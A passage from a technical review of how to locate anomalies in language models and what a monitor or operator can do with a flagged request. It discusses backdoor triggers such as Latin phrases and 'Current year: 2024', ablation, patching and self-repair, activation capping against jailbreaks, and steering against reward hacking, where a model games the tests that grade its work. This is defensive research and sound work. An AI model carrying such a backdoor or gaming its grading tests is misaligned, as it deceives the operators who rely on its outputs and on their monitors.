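| 4.1 and 3.9 | −40 | 5 |

Setting the neuron to zero moves it past its value on the false statement in both pairs. Setting it to its average leaves half the signal in the first pair and makes the signal five times stronger in the second. An operator without a matching input doesn't know a′, so they can't tell how much a replacement weakens or strengthens the signal.

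Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over trusted inputs should work well if the neuron responds only to a backdoor's trigger, because its activation on every trusted input will already be close to that average. It works less well for a component that carries the trigger's signal and also contributes to the model's ordinary behaviour, because the replacement removes both.

### A backdoor that uses ordinary heads

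Some backdoors do rely on components of this kind. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose developers inserted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers asked whether the heads that respond to the trigger are the ones that normally control the output language.

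They took 1,000 English passages and split each into a context and a continuation, which they translated. To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on an English context followed by a fake trigger of the same length. They replaced one head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first word of the foreign continuation became. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and replaced a head's output on an English context with its average on contexts in the target language.

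They then compared the top ten heads from each test. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six heads, whereas two random lists would usually share none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, three heads in layers 27 and 30 stood out in both tests for French.

The trigger had taken effect in much earlier layers. When the researchers patched whole layers at the positions of the trigger words, they found that the information distinguishing real triggers from fake ones formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. The late heads have a large causal effect, but they are not faulty. They produce French when something upstream indicates French, as they do on any French text.

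Lasnier and colleagues conclude that monitors looking for out-of-distribution activations may miss backdoors that reuse existing components. This seems right for a monitor that scores each head separately and has French text in its trusted set. A monitor that considers components together could still detect that the language heads indicate French while the context is in English. This backdoor can also reuse existing components easily because the model can already produce French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

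Ablating the heads shared by both lists made the models worse at predicting German continuations, but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models, which saw a lot of it in training. Other heads may also have made up for the missing ones.

### When every head in a layer matters

In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues ablated single attention heads in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024". They made each ablated head attend equally to all the preceding tokens instead of deleting its output, so it still passed on information but no longer favoured some tokens over others.

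In layer 18, the layer most important to the backdoor, ablating a single head reduced the attack's success rate by 40% on average, with reductions ranging from 39.8% to 43.2%. These results are so similar that ranking the heads within the layer would mean very little. The backdoor may depend on the whole layer, or it may be fragile enough that disturbing any one head disrupts it.

The researchers then trained two more backdoors into the model as part of a defence. The most important layer for the original trigger moved from 18 to 4, and ablating a single head there reduced the success rate by 94% on average. Further training can therefore change the causal location of a backdoor, even if the trigger stays the same. An operator who updates a model after locating a backdoor would have to locate it again.

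### Disturbances injected at a known layer

A backdoor's exact starting point is usually uncertain, but researchers can avoid this problem by adding a vector to the residual stream themselves. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prompt containing five sentences and added a vector representing a concept to one of them at layer 2. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they measured how much the last token attended to each sentence with and without the vector. They then checked whether attention increased most for the sentence with the added vector, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

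| Layers | Heads' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 13% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4–8 | 67–97% |
| 20–31 | 37% |

In layer 3, immediately after the disturbance, all 32 heads pointed to the right sentence every time. Accuracy fell in later layers, partly because those layers weakened the disturbance by moving the residual stream back towards its usual course.

Meanwhile, the evidence at the last token grew stronger. Converting the residual stream at that position directly into an answer identified the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Someone reading only the last token would find the disturbance most visible around layer 20, although it began at layer 2. The late peaks in Min and colleagues' backdoor tests, which also used the last position, may have the same explanation.

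These results suggest looking for the earliest layer with a clear anomaly rather than the layer with the largest one. But this was an easy case, because the researchers could compare each run with an undisturbed one. The added vector also seems to have been large compared with normal activity in layer 3, since every head there had perfect accuracy. In addition, the researchers located a sentence in the text rather than a component of the model.

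*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar experiment that did test components. The researchers added concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It answered yes in 39% of these runs and in none of the runs without an injection. They then replaced the output of each later MLP block and attention layer with its average from runs without an injection.

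The MLP block in layer 45, eight layers after the disturbance, had the most influence on the answer. Replacing its output reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, while replacing any attention layer made little difference. It was also the only component that significantly increased detection when the researchers copied its output from disturbed runs into undisturbed ones.

Breaking the MLP blocks into learned features showed that hundreds of thousands of features in the layers soon after the injection responded weakly to it. Removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. Together, the early features suppressed a much smaller group of later features that normally push the model towards answering "no". Returning the top features in this later group to their normal levels reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

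Single-component tests tend to favour a bottleneck like this over a widely distributed source. The later features would also rank near the bottom if only high activations counted as hits, because their activity is unusually low.

### Components that make up for each other

Removing a component sometimes has little effect because others compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much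 damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and the negative contributions of later MLP blocks shrank. For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also harm the components that depend on it.

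Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is the self-repair. Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

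Some self-repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before producing its output. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so this rescaling makes the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of it. If rescaling increases the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

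Ahmad and colleagues explain much of the rest differently. They argue that the compensating components counteract another component all the time, rather than switching on when it fails. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the later one's subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5.

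To test this, they changed the activations of the one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's true-or-false judgement by different amounts, and measured how 81 later components responded. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the size of the change, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. A linear response fits components that constantly oppose the main neurons better than backups that become active only when those neurons fail. The evidence comes mainly from one task, though seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-copying circuit behaved the same way.

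On either account, ablation correctly measures the effect of removing one component but understates how much that component contributed. It can also miss backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

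The method needs to start with a correct list of main components. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, below chance. A monitor's ranking would often supply a wrong list. Even when the main components were known, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average correlation of 0.12 in tests covering four kinds of mechanism.

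Delta debugging has an advantage when components are redundant because it starts by changing large groups of them. If two redundant components are in the same group, restoring that group's normal activations removes the behaviour, and the search continues inside the group. If they are in different groups, the search may still find one by adding triggered activations to the normal run, where either one is enough to cause the behaviour. It would then stop and could miss the other, so the experimenter would have to restore the component it found and check whether the behaviour is gone.

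It isn't clear how much self-repair protects backdoors. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, single heads had large effects, which suggests that self-repair gave the backdoor little protection, at least at that layer.

### Which weights store the behaviour?

All these tests change activations. In Weight Patching, Sun and colleagues instead copy one component's weights from a further-trained model into its base model. This resembles using delta debugging on two versions of a program to find the code change that introduced a bug.

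Their main experiments used three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six kinds of instruction, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas. To measure whether a model had registered an instruction, they averaged the difference in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with and without it. This gave a direction at one position in a middle or late layer. Let F be how closely the residual stream there matches this direction. For a given input, a component's score is

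score(c) = [F(base model with c's trained weights) − F(base model)] / [F(trained model) − F(base model)]

They compared this with a version of activation patching that used the same input and F, but copied the component's activation from the trained model instead of its weights. On the capital-letters task, the two methods identified few of the same components. Copying activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers.

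Further tests supported the idea that these components have different roles. Removing a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced the trained model's performance, but copying them into the base model recovered little of it, because the base model lacks the upstream signal that the heads gather. The early neurons and the later neurons, which turn the signal into text, had large effects in both tests. The early neurons worked as a group, since removing a fairly small set could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The later neurons acted more independently of one another.

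The researchers also traced which neurons feed into the middle-layer heads. Across the top 20 heads, an average of 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, were also among those that Weight Patching identified. For the best-matching head, the average was 54% to 57%. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but it isn't fully independent evidence. Both the tracing and the approximation used to screen neurons for Weight Patching multiply each neuron's change in weights by a gradient, so neurons that changed a lot in training would tend to rank highly in both.

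That approximation is necessary because exact tests are so slow. These are the average times for one task, on three graphics cards:

| Model | Exact test of every neuron | Gradient estimate | Top 1,000 neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

On the larger models, the estimate misses about half of the neurons that the exact test ranks highest, so it is better for choosing candidates than for a final answer. For heads, the top 20 from the estimate and the exact test overlapped by 66% to 68%, and exact tests took less than an hour even on the largest model.

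The method also can't detect what is stored in weights after the layer where the researchers measure F, because those weights can't affect F and so score zero. The source and the gathering heads both come before that layer, so the finding that the source lies earlier than the heads still stands, but the scores can't rule out further storage in later layers. The researchers also left out other kinds of instruction because they couldn't extract a reliable direction for them.

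Sun and colleagues did not test their method on a backdoor. It might work on one if the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public base model, because the investigator could then compare the two. Flagged inputs and their normal counterparts could supply the direction. But if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, as the Gaperon developers did deliberately, the investigator may have no clean model to compare with.

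### What each method can locate

The three senses of location from the first section need different evidence:

| Method | Where the anomaly is visible | Where it affects the output | Which weights store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly scores and spectra | yes | no | no |
| Attribution patching | no | estimates only | no |
| Ablation | no | yes, but can miss components with backups | no |
| Activation and path patching | no | yes, for the inputs and output measure used | no |
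| Weight Patching | no | only the effect of the copied weights | yes, relative to a comparison model |

None of the patching experiments compared a detector's score for each component with the effect of patching that component on the same flagged inputs, so there is no estimate of how often the component rated most anomalous is a cause of the behaviour.

An operator who has only the suspect model and a trusted set can find where an anomaly is visible. If they also have a suitable replacement for the normal activations, they can find where the anomaly affects the output. To find the weights responsible, they need a second model or a way to change the weights and observe the effect on behaviour.

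## Does knowing the location improve the immediate response to a flagged input?

When a monitor flags a request, the operator has to decide what to do with it, often while the user is waiting. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC called this step "a bit confusing". He said the standard idea is to take the model offline and retrain it to stop doing the bad thing. That may protect later users, but the operator still has to answer or refuse the flagged request.

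Xu compares anomaly detection to quality control in a factory that measures its widgets and doesn't sell those several standard deviations from average. The equivalent for a model is to withhold the answer, which doesn't require knowing where the anomaly is. But Xu also sees a risk of flagging too much. If every trusted input dates from before 2023, a detector might flag requests made in 2024 simply because the date is new. The main reason to locate the anomaly while a request is still being processed is that it could allow a response that does less damage to good requests flagged by mistake.

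### The possible responses

| Response | Needs a location in the model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | no | loses every good request that the monitor flags |
| Generate the answer again | no | the same input may cause the same behaviour |
| Pass the request to a person | no | slow and expensive |
| Take the model offline and retrain it | no | stops the service for everyone |
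| Delete suspicious words from the input | no, only a location in the text | may delete words that matter |
| Ablate a component | yes | also removes the component's normal work |
| Restore a component's usual value | yes | may erase unusual but legitimate information |
| Steer a layer | yes, and a direction | may change other behaviour too |

Min and colleagues' monitor withholds the answer. Regenerating it with the same model is a weak defence against a backdoor because the trigger is still in the prompt. A second model without the backdoor could give a normal answer.

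Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The vector is usually the average difference in activations between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out that researchers use the same operations, ablation and patching, both to diagnose a behaviour and to control it. When the aim is control, they assume someone has already located the target.

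### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which would lead to a bad answer. Its monitor flags 95% of those 100 (95 requests) and 15% of the rest (1,485 requests). Now suppose a local intervention on the flagged requests would prevent 80% of the bad answers and preserve 90% of the good ones. These last two rates are assumptions.

| Response to a flag | Bad answers that get through | Good answers lost |
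|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Block | 5 | 1,485 |
| Intervene locally | 24 | about 149 |

Compared with blocking, the local intervention saves about 1,336 good answers but lets 19 more bad ones through. Blocking is therefore better if one bad answer does more harm than losing about 70 good ones. This is probably the case when the model can transfer money, but probably not when the worst it can do is insult someone.

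The case for local intervention weakens as monitors improve. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would flag only 99 good requests. Intervening would save 89 of them, and blocking would be better whenever one bad answer was worse than losing about five good ones.

Blocking is harder to justify on long tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that took about three hours per task on average and up to 120 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 120-turn task would have a 70% chance of at least one. Blocking would then throw away hours of good work on most tasks of that length.

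None of this shows that the operator needs to know where the anomaly is. Suppose intervening at the same layer on every flagged input would neutralize 75% of the bad requests and preserve 88% of the good answers. Locating the anomaly on each input would then stop only about five more bad answers and save about 30 more good ones. The rest of the benefit would come from the fixed-layer intervention.

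### Giving the location credit

To show that localization helps, an experiment must compare intervening on the located component with intervening elsewhere, such as on a random component. If disturbing any component by the same amount works equally well, the ranking was unnecessary. In Lin and colleagues' backdoored model, ablating any single head in the most important layer worked about equally well, so an operator who ablated the top-ranked head might wrongly credit the ranking.

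The operator should also compare localization with intervening on a fixed layer chosen beforehand, and with intervening on all layers at once. If one fixed layer works for almost every input, the operator doesn't need to locate the anomaly during a live request. Intervening on all layers requires no choice of location.

The interventions need to be equally strong, and this takes some care because the residual stream's typical length changes with depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures relative strength as

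η = (length of the added vector) / (typical length of the residual stream at that layer)

Adding a vector of length 10 is a 20% change at a layer where the stream's typical length is 50, but only a 5% change at a layer where it is 200. A comparison that used the same vector length at both layers would favour the first.

Raj found that steering vectors worked much better than random vectors of the same length, vectors calculated from shuffled labels, and vectors with matched side effects. These controls test the choice of direction at a fixed layer. A test of location would use the same method to choose the direction but intervene at other layers.

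Raj also fixed every setting before testing on new data. When steering was allowed to lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on any of three benchmarks, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 72.7% did. An intervention that looks harmless on the data used to tune it may therefore do more damage once deployed.

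### Restoring activations to their normal range

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to an anomaly monitor with a local response. They used BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters, to classify texts, and trained backdoors into it with four kinds of trigger: rare words, an added sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. Their detector records the normal range of each number in each layer's output vector, and flags an input if unusually many of these numbers are out of range.

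On a flagged input, the system changes each value outside its allowed interval to the nearest endpoint. For example, if the interval is −0.5 to 0.8, a value of 2.3 becomes 0.8. Yi and colleagues calculated the intervals from clean examples, making them as narrow as possible without losing much accuracy.

These are the averages over four datasets and the four kinds of trigger, with the detector set to flag about 20% of normal inputs:

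| | Normal inputs classified correctly | Triggered inputs classified correctly | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting suspicious words (ONION) | 88.1% | 24.4% | 75.1% |
| Deleting suspicious words (AttDef) | 88.9% | 28.4% | 71.2% |
| Restoring activations on flagged inputs | 93.1% | 73.7% | 23.9% |
| Restoring activations on all inputs | 90.7% | 75.3% | 22.3% |
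| Model without a backdoor | 94.3% | 85.1% | – |

Restoration worked far better than deleting words, especially against style and sentence-structure triggers, which have no trigger word to delete. Some of the remaining 23.9% are probably ordinary mistakes, since even a model without a backdoor misclassified 15% of the triggered texts. Restoration also remained fairly effective against backdoors trained to keep activations close to normal. On one dataset, that training lowered the share of triggered inputs classified correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the trigger.

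The results make the assumed rates in the 10,000-request example look reasonable, at least for small text classifiers. Restoring activations on every input kept about 96% of the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, and 78% of triggered inputs no longer got the attacker's label.

However, this success did not depend on locating the backdoor. Yi and colleagues say that they can't precisely locate the relevant neurons without knowing the trigger, so the detector counts extreme values throughout the network and the restoration step corrects them wherever they occur. Comparing the third and fourth rows shows that the flag saved 2.4 points of accuracy on normal inputs. Measuring the value of location would require restoring only the most suspicious layer and checking whether that preserved more accuracy or removed less of the attack.

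*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a similar idea to much larger models. It identifies a direction in the residual stream that separates a chatbot's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. Some jailbreaks work by assigning the model another character, which moves its activations away from the assistant end. The remedy, called activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the projection p of the residual stream onto that direction:

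new p = max(p, τ)

If τ is 2, a projection of 5 stays at 5, while a projection of −1 rises to 2. Because the intervention does nothing when the projection is already normal, it needs no separate trigger.

With the best combination of threshold and layers that the researchers tried, capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The effect depended on the depth of the capped layers, but once the researchers had chosen a range for a model, they used it for every input.

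Meek and colleagues used capping to reduce reward hacking, in which a model games the tests that grade its work instead of doing the task. They looked for the relevant direction at every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-27B but intervened only at layer 35. They report a significant reduction in reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability. Here too, the model's state on each token determines whether the system intervenes, but the layer is fixed.

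### Triggering a refusal

Conditional activation steering separates the decision to intervene from the intervention. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) check whether the activations at one layer resemble those produced by a known category of harmful request. If they do, the system adds a vector that makes the model refuse. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the check is at layer 7.

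| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the refusal vector to every request made the models refuse harmless requests too, so the steering had to be conditional. But the researchers chose the layers by hand in advance. The experiment shows that knowing when to intervene helps, but it gives no evidence that choosing a location for each input would help.

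The outcome is also a refusal, which the operator could produce without changing the model's activations. If the check wrongly flags a harmless request, the user loses the answer, as they would under blocking. Steering is more useful when it lets the model continue the task, as capping does.

### Choosing layers for each input

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether the best layer to steer differs from one input to the next. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards 13 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. They measured "steerability" as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. On average, the best layer for an input was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

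Using each input's best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Some gain was inevitable, because Gadgil and colleagues tried every layer on each input and kept the one that worked best. An operator can't do this for a live request, since it requires knowing the right answer. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. With a standard steering vector, using the predicted layer instead of the best fixed layer raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). These gains are much smaller than those from trying every layer. Choosing the layer added less than a second per input.

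Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, asked what such gains consist of. They steered three layers at a time in two models with eight billion parameters, Llama-3 and Aya, using yes-or-no questions about six personality traits and opinions. The table gives the average increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, leaving out questions where the model was already at least 99% sure of it:

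| Layers steered | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| The best fixed set of three | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| One of two fixed sets, depending on the predicted target answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Three layers predicted for each input | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| The best three for each input, in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Predicting three layers for each input beat the best fixed set on Llama but not on Aya. Using two fixed sets, one for "yes" and one for "no", worked as well as per-input prediction on Llama and better on Aya. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to steer towards, and choosing layers for each input added little. The results for Aya are less certain because some traits had very few questions with room for improvement (eight in one case).

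Nelwan and Wicaksono also took the layers that worked best for one input and tried them on another input with the same target answer. An input's own layers always worked better on average, but this comparison also relies on hindsight, because the search had chosen those layers for their effect on that input. The result shows that the best layers differ between inputs, but not that anyone could identify them in time.

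Steering more layers did not reliably make up for choosing them poorly. Steering a fixed set of five layers, picked for their individual effects, turned 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228. The adaptive system chooses which layers to steer and how many. This took 76 milliseconds per prompt, which made the whole process 2.3% slower than a fixed-layer method for a 200-token answer.

Other work on where to steer uses the same locations for every input. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that steering layers chosen by a simple rule worked much better than steering a random half of the layers or all of them, although it tuned the strength for its own choice of layers. *IDEEA* (2026) steers a selected group of attention heads and adapts the direction to each input by finding the cluster of earlier activations closest to the new one. Given Nelwan and Wicaksono's results, adapting the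 direction may be more valuable than selecting the heads.

### Choosing neurons at each step

The best evidence that an input-specific location helps comes from work on individual numbers within a layer's vector. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) steered models away from toxic text by changing only some of the numbers in one fixed layer's vector. For each number, they estimated one normal distribution from toxic text and another from non-toxic text. At every step, the system steers a number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. For example, if a number averages 1.0 on toxic text and 0.2 on non-toxic text, with the same spread, the system steers it only when it exceeds 0.6.

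They compared this with steering the whole vector, and with steering a fixed set of numbers that distinguish toxic from non-toxic text reliably. All the methods in the table use the same rule, called DSAS, to decide how strongly to steer at each step. For each one, the table gives the lowest toxicity rate within a fixed limit on lost ability:

| What the system steered | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
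|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| The whole vector | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| A fixed set of numbers | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| Numbers that currently look toxic | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| Numbers in the fixed set that currently look toxic | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Choosing the numbers again at each step worked better than using the fixed set in both models. It worked better in seven of all eight comparisons, which also covered another rule for when to steer and the removal of topics such as football. Choosing again adds only a few arithmetic operations per number and requires no extra runs of the model.

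A random selection of the same size would be a useful further control, because it might bring part of the same benefit. Changing fewer numbers does less damage, so the operator can steer them harder. One result suggests that it also matters which numbers are chosen. A cruder rule steered every number within its usual range for toxic text, even if the value was just as typical of harmless text. On Gemma, it lowered the toxicity rate only to 3.80%, slightly worse than steering the whole vector. On Qwen, however, it lowered the rate to 2.60%, which was clearly better than steering the whole vector.

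The selected numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, although Fereidouni et al. and Yi et al. call them neurons. Knowing which coordinates to change therefore doesn't identify the component responsible.

The table below shows what the main comparisons in these experiments included. A dash means that they did not include that control.

| Experiment | Where it intervened | Random place | Fixed place | Everywhere |
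|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | extreme values in any layer | – | – | already acts in all layers |
| Lee and colleagues | fixed layers | – | – | – |
| *The Assistant Axis* | a fixed range of layers | – | other fixed ranges | – |
| *Selective Steering* | a fixed set of layers | yes | – | yes |
| Gadgil and colleagues | one layer per input | – | yes | – |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | up to five layers per input | another input's layers | yes | yes |
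| Fereidouni and colleagues | part of one layer's vector, chosen at each step | – | yes | yes, within the layer |

The three experiments that adapted the location to the input all relied on labelled examples of the behaviour to be changed. An anomaly monitor has no such examples, so it could not train these layer predictors or estimate the toxic distribution. Restoring activations to their normal range needs only normal examples, so it is the most natural response for an anomaly monitor. It is also the response that has worked without a location.

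### Finding the location in time

Knowing the location helps the immediate response only if the operator can find it before the model answers. Min and colleagues' layer scores are ready in time, but they show only where the anomaly is visible, which in the invoice example is layer 35. The push towards "approve" comes from layer 20, so replacing what layer 35 adds with its trusted average would leave that push in place. Replacing the entire residual stream at layer 35 with its trusted average would remove the push, but also most of what the model had worked out about the invoice.

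Testing for causes takes longer, and patching works best with a normal version of the input, which the operator usually doesn't have. Even when the test identifies the right component, self-repair can undo part of the effect of ablating it.

However, the operator could block the first few flagged requests, locate the cause offline without keeping a user waiting, and prepare an intervention for later requests that raise the same kind of flag. Knowing the location would then improve the response to a repeated attack, but the intervention would be a fixed one by then, and the operator might prefer to change the weights.

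## Does knowing the location help people investigate and repair the model afterwards?

Someone investigating a flag afterwards has time to test several suspect components, so even an unreliable ranking may help. The main questions at this stage are whether people find the cause faster with a list of suspects and whether changing the located component repairs a model better than changing something else. Most of the evidence on the first question is about programmers.

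### Debugging with a ranked list

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), gave 24 graduate students two bugs to fix, allowing 30 minutes for each. In a version of Tetris, square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, stopped with an error about mismatched tags. One group had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for the Tetris bug, but only an ordinary debugger for NanoXML. The other group had the list for NanoXML and not for Tetris. These are the average times in minutes and seconds:

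| | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, whole group | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten students who fixed both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant. That result is weak evidence by itself because the researchers selected those ten students for having done well, but an earlier run of the experiment also found a significant benefit on Tetris. The list made no clear difference on NanoXML, which was harder to fix (10 students succeeded, compared with 18 for Tetris).

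Parnin and Orso then tested whether the fault's place in the list mattered. Ten more students had the list for both bugs, but for one group the researchers moved the faulty Tetris statement from 7th place to 35th, and the faulty NanoXML statement from 83rd to 16th. That group took longer on both bugs: 12:36 compared with 10:12 on Tetris, and 18:30 compared with 15:12 on NanoXML, where its list ranked the fault higher. Neither difference was significant. Four students with the altered list still reached the Tetris bug, through a 3rd-place statement in the same function.

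Records of what the students clicked help to explain this. Most jumped around the list, looking for statements that fitted their own theory of the bug, and changed direction about ten times each. Of the ten students who opened the faulty statement from the list, only one stopped using the list at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Accuracy measures such as the EXAM score assume that a programmer recognizes the defect on reaching it, and these students mostly didn't. They asked for variable values and an explanation of why each statement was on the list. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) responds to this kind of problem with an interactive tool that uses the programmer's feedback.

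### A better list and a better result

Xia, Bao and colleagues got a much more favourable result in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (2016). They recruited 36 professional programmers with three or four years of experience and took 16 real bugs from four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines each. Each participant tried to fix four bugs in about three hours. The researchers made up lists of ten statements instead of running a real localization tool. One group got lists with the fault in the top five, another got lists with the fault between sixth and tenth place, and the last group got no list.

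| | Fault in top five | Fault sixth to tenth | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 47 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

All the differences in time are significant. They probably understate the benefit, because the averages leave out failed attempts, which were most common without a list. One bug, for example, came from dividing a whole number by 2 and losing the remainder. None of the three programmers without a list fixed it. One suspected a loss of precision, but couldn't tell which of the program's many calculations was responsible. The three whose list had the fault in its top five fixed it in 7 to 16 minutes.

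The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the quality of the lists. Xia and colleagues argue that moving a fault from 83rd to 16th place only replaces a very bad rank with a bad one, and that people stop trusting the list in either case. Their participants' behaviour supports this, since 75% of those with a list checked the top five statements in order, but only 33% continued in order to the sixth. Parnin and Orso also had so few students in each group that they could detect only a very large effect of rank. Their students had a description of each failure and could search for code containing words like "rotation". The professionals had only the tests, so they had more to gain from being told where to start.

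The made-up lists were unrealistic in that, apart from the fault, they contained random statements that had run during the tests, whereas a real tool would list statements that correlate with the failure. Correlated statements could be more distracting, or more helpful if they are close to the bug, as in Tetris.

Real tools are also less accurate. In tests by Pearson and colleagues, DStar ranked a faulty statement in the top five for 30% of real bugs, and between sixth and tenth for another 9%. If the times above applied to those bugs and the list made no difference to the rest, the average fix would take about 21 minutes instead of 26. But if each list without the fault wasted nine minutes, the lists would save no time on average.

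### What a location tells an investigator

A suspicious neuron needs more explanation than a faulty line of code, because a programmer can read the line but sees only a few thousand weights in the neuron. DEFault++, the tool by Jahan and colleagues, helped developers choose the right repair for faulty transformers, but it gave them a likely cause as well as a location. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by the group that developed DeepLocalize, also points out that a developer who has located a fault still has to decide what to do about it. The group's next tool, DeepDiagnosis, therefore suggested a repair for each of the eight kinds of problem it could recognize.

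A location can help an investigation even if it is useless for repair. Switching off the feature that Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked first didn't improve GPT-2's answers, but the feature did point to a word that most of the failures had in common. Someone investigating a backdoor could use a ranking the same way, by checking which words in the flagged inputs activate the top few neurons. If one of those words turned out to be the trigger, replacing it with an ordinary word would produce the matching normal input that activation patching needs. This would work even if the neuron only detected the trigger and had no influence on the output.

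### Editing a fact where the model stores it

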